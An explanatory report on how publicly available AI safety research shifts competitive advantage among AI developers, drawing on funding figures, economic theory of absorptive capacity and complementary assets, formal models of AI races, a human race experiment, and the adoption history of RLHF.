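# How Safety Research Shifts Competitive Advantage Among AI Developers

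## Safety research, competing developers and who can profit from public knowledge

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence less likely to cause harm. Much of it is technical. Researchers develop ways to train models to refuse to help with crimes, study the inner workings of models to learn how they reach an answer, and test them for dangerous skills such as breaking into computer networks. Other work proposes institutional measures, such as inspections or rules for reporting accidents. Safety researchers often publish their results for anyone to use, because a better technique protects the public only once AI companies adopt it.

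AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models, and they compete with one another. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. All developers can download the same safety paper for free, but it may help one a great deal and another very little. A charity that funds safety research may therefore alter the competition between developers without intending to.

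### Who does the research and who pays

Developers, universities, non-profits and government institutes all produce safety research, and their shares depend heavily on how papers are credited. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 dataset, used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, and the yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led the most safety papers (48), followed by the Quebec institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Developers rank highest if a paper is credited to every organisation where one of its authors worked, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Developers' staff evidently work on many projects that outsiders lead, and they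 presumably learn the results early.

Much safety research appears outside conferences, in reports, blog posts and papers that were never submitted. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a much broader definition of safety, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The biggest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

Philanthropy funds much of the safety research done outside developers, and its budget has grown very fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder today. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track for more than $1 billion for the year, according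 to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Single grants now reach $160 million, the amount given to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals people intend). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and exclude what developers spend on their own safety teams.

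Some funders of safety research have a stake in the competition between AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, owns a large part of OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a pooled research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, donates its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that its policy grants stay free of any financial interest.

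### Outputs and channels

A safety research output is anything that safety work produces and others can use: a method, a finding, a warning, a trained person, a test, a tool or a proposed rule. Competitive advantage is whatever lets one developer build, sell, hire, raise money or get permission more easily than its rivals. These outputs can give a developer an advantage through six channels.

- Methods: a developer builds a published technique into its models and saves the cost of inventing it.
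- Published findings and warnings: a developer learns from a paper what works or what to fear, and sometimes the paper embarrasses the company whose model it describes.
- Trained people: a researcher who learned the trade on a grant takes a job with one developer, and its rivals go without.
- Evaluation tools: a developer uses an evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, to find faults sooner or to reassure buyers.
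- Reputation: a record of safety work makes customers, recruits, investors or officials readier to deal with a developer.
- Rules: research shapes a law or a standard that some developers can meet more cheaply than others.

### Why a free paper is worth more to some readers

A company has to understand a safety paper before it can profit from it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that firms develop much of it as a by-product of their own research. A company where nobody has trained a large model will struggle to tell which new papers matter, and may not get a method to work even if someone points it out.

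Hiring is of limited help because using outside knowledge depends partly on things specific to the firm, such as its routines and its unwritten knowledge of what has already failed. New technical staff take a long time to learn these. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing can suffer what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". It no longer recognizes the signs that it should start investing again, and catching up costs more the longer it waits.

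Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory that firms do research partly to learn from outside knowledge, using the research spending of 1,719 business units in American manufacturing from 1975 to 1977. If the theory is right, firms should spend more where outside knowledge is both plentiful and hard to absorb. Spending rose with the relevance of basic science, which is remote from firms' needs, but not with the relevance of applied science, which is closer to ready for use. The exception was computer science, an applied field where spending did rise with relevance, and Cohen and Levinthal suggested this was because the field was advancing quickly.

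This evidence is indirect, because it measures firms' spending rather than their learning, and it comes from makers of products like chemicals and machinery half a century ago. But in the theory, learning is hard when knowledge is complex, builds on itself, moves fast and is poorly written down, and this describes AI research rather well. The theory also implies that where anyone can use outside knowledge without expertise, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to absorb that knowledge. Coding agents that can reimplement a published method may be moving AI some way towards that case. If so, small developers will find it easier to copy methods, though not necessarily to profit from them.

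*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) examines who earns money from an innovation. The leading example in its revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI invented the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973, but lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing for such a sophisticated machine. EMI could not provide them, but General Electric and Technicare could, and they were also able to copy the scanner's essential features. In 1979, EMI's inventor shared the Nobel Prize, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

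EMI lacked what Teece calls complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from an idea. How much these assets matter depends on how easily others can copy the idea. Ideas range from the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which its owner can keep secret, to the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure that anyone can use. A published safety method is like the simplex algorithm. When an idea is this easy to copy, profit tends to go to whoever controls the specialised, hard-to-acquire complementary assets, and in rare cases those owners could take all of it.

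In AI the assets are computing power, data, customers and distribution. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. The report also notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can study. A competitor can rent computing power, but generally not a record of how millions of people use a product and try to abuse it. Teece adds, however, that such assets matter little while an industry is still searching for its standard design, so safety techniques that nobody has settled on may spread their benefits more evenly than mature ones.

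Suppose a university group publishes a paper on a detector that takes little compute and uses a model's internal activity to flag requests for help with weapons. Three developers read the paper.

The frontier developer already employs people who study model internals, and they reproduce the result in a few weeks. It can train the detector on its logs of real attacks. It also answers so many requests a day that a tiny saving on each one covers the cost of the work many times over.

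A start-up with fifteen engineers trains a modest model for law firms. It doesn't use the paper's findings because none of its engineers has worked on model internals, hardly anyone has attacked its product, and applying the findings would take an engineer a month and save less than that month costs.

The last reader is an open-weight developer, which publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download and run. It has the expertise and the computing power, but the detector protects only the copies that the developer runs on its own servers. People who download the model can leave the detector off.

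The ranking could change with a different paper. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats. Every copy of the model has that protection, so it is worth most to the developer that gives copies away. The frontier developer needs it less because it can also block dangerous requests on its own servers. Money and size alone are therefore a poor guide to who benefits, and an analyst has to ask which assets a particular research output requires and who holds them.

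### Why developers do too little of it

Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI safety. A low risk of catastrophe fits the definition completely, since even developers that did nothing to reduce the risk benefit. Published safety knowledge fits less well because, although anyone may read it, readers without expertise or complementary assets are excluded from most of the commercial benefit.

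Goods of this kind tend to be underfunded. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $6 million to each of three developers. The total benefit is $18 million, so the project is worth doing. But a developer that pays for it alone loses $4 million, while its two rivals read the results and gain $6 million each. This benefit to parties who did not pay is called a spillover, and it gives every developer a reason to wait for another to fund the research.

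Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that high fixed costs make things worse. A developer must pay the $10 million at the start, however many customers it has. One company serving the whole market would collect the full $18 million and go ahead. If three developers split the market equally, each must spread the same cost over a third of the sales.

None of this applies to safety work that also improves the product. Trout's example is hallucination, when models present invented claims as fact. A developer that solved it would win customers, so developers work on it unprompted. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question also mentioned milder, more common harms, such as biased decisions, just as many wanted more priority for it,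 but fewer wanted "much more". He reads this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. That is plausible, though the survey measured opinions about priorities, not budgets.

Cohen and Levinthal found that spillovers can also encourage research, because a firm's own researchers are more valuable when they have more of its rivals' findings to use. In two of the four industry groups they could examine separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where spillovers were larger. This helps explain why a developer would run a safety team whose findings mostly become public. But they also found that spillovers discouraged research more in concentrated industries, where one firm's advance does more damage to the others. Frontier AI has only a handful of serious competitors, so an undersupply of safety research still looks likelier there, especially for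 work on rare disasters.

This matters for a funder choosing projects because the research that developers neglect most has little use in products, so it will probably shift advantage little through the methods channel. The people it trains could still shift advantage, since any developer can hire them. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety work advances what models can do, which blurs the line between research that is useful in products and research that isn't.

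### Common gain and relative shift

An output can help every developer but help one more than the others. The common gain is the benefit that all of them share, which leaves their relative positions unchanged. The relative shift is one developer's gain minus the average gain of its rivals. The table shows both measures for the detector and the data filter, using invented gains in millions of dollars. Each gain is what the developer would have had to spend to get the same benefit by itself.

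| Developer | Detector: gain | Detector: relative shift | Data filter: gain | Data filter: relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 10 | +7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Open-weight | 4 | −1.5 | 8 | +4.5 |
| Start-up | 1 | −6 | 2 | −4.5 |

The frontier developer gains $10 million from the detector, which is $7.5 million more than the average of its rivals' gains of $4 million and $1 million. The common gain is the smallest figure in each column of gains: $1 million for the detector and $2 million for the filter. Both papers create $15 million of benefit in total, so a funder who looked only at the total would think them equal, even though the detector moves the frontier developer well ahead of its rivals' average and the filter leaves it level with that average.

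The shifts in each column add up to zero because a developer can move ahead only relative to the others. The start-up gains from both papers, but its relative position worsens each time. Gains can also be negative, as when a published warning drives away a developer's customers, and then there is no common gain.

The same dollar gain can matter more to a small developer than to a large one. If each of the three developers gained $5 million, every relative shift would be zero, but the money might keep the start-up in business for another year while barely showing in the frontier developer's accounts. An analyst who cares about small developers surviving should therefore also express each gain as a share of the developer's budget. Whether a developer that pulls ahead then speeds up or takes more care is a separate question for models of the race itself.

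## Deciding what to measure: lead, pace or risk

A piece of safety research can change which developer leads, how fast the whole field moves and how likely a disaster is. But a finding can also speed everyone up without changing who is ahead, or make disaster less likely without changing either the order or the speed. The relative shift measures only the change in the lead. To estimate the effect on pace or risk, an analyst also has to know how developers respond to one another. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of races to study these responses.

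### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets as how quickly the team could finish without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

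A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal, which happens at

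s = Δ / e

or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.3, the follower's is 1.1 and enmity is 0.5. The lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A research finding then adds 0.1 to one team's capability. If it helps the leader, the lead grows to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If it helps the follower, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The table adds two more cases and uses the winner's score to measure pace.

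| Effect of the finding | Lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.9 |
| Adds 0.1 to the leader | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Adds 0.1 to the follower | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.1 |
| Adds 0.1 to both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.0 |
| Halves the cost of precautions for both | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.9 |

When the finding helps the leader, the AI arrives later, because the leader gains 0.1 in capability but gives up 0.2 for extra caution. The last row slightly extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which fixes how much each unit of safety lowers a developer's score. If a unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit, the winner can have twice as much safety for the same loss of score. The risk falls by two thirds, but a funder who tracked only the lead or the pace would see no effect.

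Even in this model, helping the follower can reduce the risk of disaster. A finding that added 0.5 to its capability would put it 0.3 ahead of the old leader, and the chance of disaster would drop to 40%. Reducing enmity also helps. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If every team pledged half of the prize to causes that its rivals valued as much as winning, the effective enmity in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the winner's safety would double.

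Public tests that rank models can also affect risk, because they show developers who is ahead. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, and 67% when everybody knows all of them. But this result depends on the model used. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees a win.

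The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, each team decides once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and a leader always uses a bigger lead to increase safety. A real developer might instead pay dividends or try to get further ahead.

### When a closer race is safer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower a chance of winning, and its results on helping followers are less pessimistic. It models two states that want to be first to use a risky technology. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

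A follower that badly wants to win, and whose immature technology has a decent chance of working, will gamble on it straight away. If the same follower caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so the risk would fall. A follower that minds losing less, or whose technology is too weak to win with, holds back, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. The danger of helping a follower therefore depends on what it would have done without the help. An analyst would want to know whether the developer in second place is already releasing models it doesn't understand well.

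Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely, an effect they call risk compensation. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, neither deploys it until someone has fully mastered the technology. Research that cut the chance from 21% to just under 17% would therefore lead both states to deploy it before anyone had mastered the technology, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Further improvement would bring it down again.

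They conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can cut the risk substantially, or should work on making a less powerful version safer so that states use that instead. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying the dangerous version, in which case every improvement helps. The model concerns weapons, whereas an AI company can release a product to a few customers and update it weekly, so the company's behaviour probably changes less abruptly at a threshold. But a company that holds back a model until its safeguards pass a test does face a threshold, and better safeguards will bring that release forward.

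A leader might also share research in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, although alliances also help to explain the gap.

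Sharing knowledge can sustain an agreement not to race when cash payments cannot. A leader that pays its rival every year will stop once the rival is too far behind to catch up, and a rival that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower strong enough to rejoin the race if the leader cheats. When the rewards of winning are high, a deal also requires a moderate gap between the two, because a follower that is far behind can't force the leader to make a deal and one that is very close would rather race. A leader can't offer a safety method that is already public as its side of such a deal, so a funder who hopes for agreements between developers has one reason to consider timing before requiring immediate publication.

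### When cheaper inputs make developers less safe

Grants sometimes provide computing power, and some safety methods make training cheaper in general. Jensen and colleagues ask when such help makes a race safer. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with extra compute. The term θ measures how much harder a model is to make safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a heavy alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up for safety. The tax can also be negative, as with driverless cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe.

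A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and s is the odds against it causing a disaster. If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 80%.

If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the factor is 0.84, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80% to 77%. With θ at 0.5, the factor is 1.19 and the chance rises to 83%. The same reasoning underlies Jensen and colleagues' first result, that cheaper compute reduces safety among identical developers whenever θ is greater than α/β. Above that threshold, the added performance reduces safety more than the added safety spending increases it.

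Subsidies to one developer have less predictable effects. A very large subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, since rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer has resources to spare for safety. A modest one can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. In most of the simulations, the favoured developer pays half price. If the alignment tax is fairly heavy, it is better to subsidise the developer that is more productive at performance, because its longer lead eases the competitive pressure. If the tax is very heavy, it is best to give no subsidy. If the tax is light and any developer can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the less productive one, which would otherwise neglect safety to keep up.

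Many funders would like to help the most safety-conscious developer. Jensen and colleagues support this if its rivals think safety is trivially easy and only the race's winner can cause a disaster. When the difference in attitude is moderate, helping the careful developer often reduces safety. It can also reduce safety if the developer is careful because it fears a disaster more, rather than because it thinks safety is harder to achieve. Such a developer won't cut many corners even when it falls behind, but its less worried rival will, so it may be safer to keep the rival from falling behind.

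Jensen and colleagues found these patterns in computer simulations and checked them at many settings, but did not prove them. The simulations fix the size of the prize, and no developer can enter or leave. Their subsidy is also money that a developer may spend on speed, whereas a safety method that raises A or lowers θ is a different kind of help, closer to the last row of the table above. A funder considering a safety method can therefore ask how much of the saving a developer could redirect to making its models more capable.

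### How many developers there are, and how fast they go

Research can also affect the number of serious competitors, for instance by helping a struggling developer survive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In its model, when more firms split a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger share of its own resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

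When the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, each keeps racing even though it would expect to lose by reaching AGI. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the same threshold. In a market with few firms, they can make AGI safer because firms spend part of the money on safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In a crowded market, they make it more dangerous. The same grant of computing power could therefore reduce risk with three frontier developers and increase it with ten, though nobody knows where the threshold lies in reality.

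Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how pace affects risk in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research, set to serve the developers' joint interest, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If the developers instead had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute but kept racing, the chance would still be about 54%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he treats 75% as the upper end of a range. The levels are therefore less useful than the comparison, which shows that pace matters more to risk in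 this model than a fivefold increase in safety effort.

Faster safety research may not slow anyone down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that risk disaster whenever the more capable firm's AI exceeds what current safety knowledge can handle. Even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms could possibly develop AI, racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.

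Gan also finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about close races, because in their model a team can still get ahead by cutting corners, whereas under complete and instant publication no one can get ahead. Real developers publish late and keep many findings private, so openness may bring them closer together without removing the incentive to cut corners.

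### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid better immediately, whatever the other player did:

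| Own choice | Payoff if opponent plays Safe | Payoff if opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each later round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

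Fernández Domingos and Han found no effect in the tests they had registered in advance. People played Unsafe about equally often under a 60% and a 90% maximum (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and their general risk appetite did not predict their choices. The 10% group, added later, played Unsafe somewhat more often than the others (by about a third of a standard deviation).

The clearest pattern came from exploratory analysis. After an opponent played Unsafe, a participant's odds of playing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded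 first-round choices. After participants had played Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

A game like this can show that people tend to match a rival's recklessness even when it may hurt them, but it can't show how companies behave. A company has investors, lawyers, regulators and staff who might resign, and it decides over months with billions of dollars at stake. The game also leaves out harm to others, which is what most worries the theorists, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. The results also depend on the type of player. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with leading language models, and the models' strategies were more extreme than people's.

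### Does safety research hold back the careful?

Some people in AI safety worry that technical research without regulation makes the world more dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

- Developers with more capable AI improve faster, because they attract more investment and their models help with research.
- Developers with higher safety standards move more slowly, because testing takes time and compute, and failed tests mean going back to fix the model.
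- Reckless developers are likelier to cause a catastrophe than cautious ones.
- Without rules, cautious developers adopt new safety measures and reckless ones ignore them.

It follows that each new safeguard slows the cautious developers, the reckless ones pull ahead, and their lead then grows by itself.

The numbers from the first model show when this works. Suppose the two developers have capabilities of 1.3 and 1.1, and a safeguard lowers capability by 0.3. If only the leader adopts it, its rival moves 0.1 ahead and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If only the follower adopts it, the gap widens to 0.5 and the chance falls to zero, because the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead. That result depends on the leader using its lead to be more cautious, which a truly reckless developer would not do. So the argument needs either a cautious developer at or near the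 front, or a front-runner that would stay reckless however secure its lead.

The weakest premise is that safety measures slow developers down. Many do, but others attract customers, as a cure for hallucination would, or let a developer release a model sooner. For these measures, Jensen and colleagues' θ is low or negative. Reckless developers want them too, so adoption is more even across developers, although releasing a model sooner may create other risks.

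Policy also affects how evenly developers adopt safety research. A government can require every developer to use a safeguard, but only after someone has invented it and shown that it works, so research that only careful developers apply today may later become a requirement for all. The effect depends on what the rule covers. In Gan's model, compulsory audits and safety spending lower the risk but do not slow the race, because each developer still gains just as much from moving fast.

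Rivals in the models also respond differently from how the argument assumes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down as well. In Gan's model they slow down only partly, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all developers. The players in the experiment were also less likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had chosen Safe. None of this is strong evidence about real companies, but it all suggests that rivals would not speed up when a careful developer slows down. The argument looks sound for expensive safeguards that don't improve the product and that no rule is likely to require, but it is a poor reason to avoid safety research in general.

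### Work that developers would have done anyway

Another objection is that outside research may replace the developers' own. Suppose a developer wants $50 million of safety work this year because its customers and lawyers require it. A charity then pays for $10 million of the same work and publishes it. The developer cuts its own spending to $40 million. Its models are as safe as before, and it has $10 million more to spend on speeding up development.

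How much safety developers would choose by themselves therefore matters a great deal. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a provider that rents out a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. The provider invests in safety before it negotiates fees with the firms, which may then do extra safety training themselves. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the firm bears the cost. Suppose that spending $1 million on safety would save the firms $1.5 million, but the provider could capture only half of that saving, $750,000, through higher fees. The provider then doesn't invest. The firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because having fewer accidents lowers a firm's costs and can help it take business from the others.

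Tsoy's model also details how displacement could work. It adds the provider's safety data to the firm's own, after adjusting each for relevance. Other things being equal, a firm that has settled on the right total will cut its own contribution by as much as the provider adds. A public dataset would presumably have the same effect on firms that were already doing this work. The model covers everyday errors like bad advice and toxic language, where more data reliably helps, and excludes catastrophic risks.

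Outside research completely displaces a developer's own work only if it is a close substitute for what the developer had planned and the developer notices and adjusts its budget. Often these conditions aren't met. Outside research can also make a developer's own work more valuable, as Cohen and Levinthal found in some industries, and the developer may then spend more. Another version of the objection, that companies and governments may relax in the absence of public warnings, raises separate issues.

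An analyst can express displacement as a fraction. If developers would have done 70% of a $10 million project themselves within the year, the grant adds $3 million of safety work and saves them $7 million. The saving belongs in the estimate of the lead, and only the $3 million in the estimate of risk. Job advertisements, earlier publications and conversations with a developer's staff can show whether it already had people working on the problem. The fraction should be close to zero for work on rare catastrophes that no customer pays to prevent, since a grant can't displace spending nobody had planned.

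## Tracing safety methods into commercial models

Analysts can most easily estimate what developers would have done without a piece of safety research when that research produced a training method, because papers have publication dates and developers often describe how they trained their models. An analyst can look up when a method first appeared, when each developer began to use it and sometimes how much it improved a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has one of the longest records of this kind. Safety researchers developed it to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and it later helped turn language models into mass-market products.

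### How RLHF works

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a tactful refusal, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r. The scores imply a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

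P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 2 means 88%. Finally, the system uses reinforcement learning, practising by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model stands in for the person most of the time, people had to judge less than 1% of the system's interactions. Most of the tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

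Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the rankings trained a reward model. This step used 33,000 prompts.
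3. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

### Who gained on the way to ChatGPT

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had little commercial value at first, because it demonstrated its method on simulated backflips and Atari games. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote it together, so both organisations gained experience that other readers lacked.

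Contractors preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model with a hundredth as many is far cheaper to run. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. InstructGPT's final training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion operations a second). Contractors and failed experiments added to the cost.

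Although the method is cheap enough that it should suit small developers, OpenAI also had a leading model and a record of what customers typed into it. Classification and question answering, the most common tasks in public training data, made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When Ouyang and colleagues instead trained GPT-3 on each of two large public collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. This again fits Teece's pattern, because anyone could copy the algorithm but the right data came from running a product. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, since the prompts came from its own customers and the judges were its own contractors, but contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences.

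OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. OpenAI gained revenue, investors and a huge supply of real conversations, while its rivals learned that the public would use such a product. The table shows when four developers first reported RLHF in a model that customers could use.

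| Developer | Model | Date | Months after the 2017 paper | Months after the InstructGPT paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT | March 2022 | 57 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude | March 2023 | 69 | 12 |
| Google | Bard | March 2023 | 69 | 12 |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 73 | 16 |

The idea took almost five years to reach a product, but the full recipe reached three competitors in 12 to 16 months. OpenAI's advantage from the technique probably lasted about that long. Its advantage in users lasted longer, so a method can still affect developers' relative positions after competitors have adopted it.

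These lags also reflect business decisions. Anthropic published RLHF research in April 2022, one month after the InstructGPT paper, and had a first version of Claude that spring but chose not to release it. Several of its founders had worked on RLHF or GPT-3 at OpenAI. The 12-month lag was therefore much longer than the time Anthropic needed to learn the method.

### Would someone else have developed it anyway?

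Some people in AI safety think RLHF did more harm than good by making AI profitable sooner. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper, defended the work in 2023. He argued that researchers have to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that RLHF mattered little to developers' profits at the time. He thought that imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its convenient chat interface, free access and a better underlying model.

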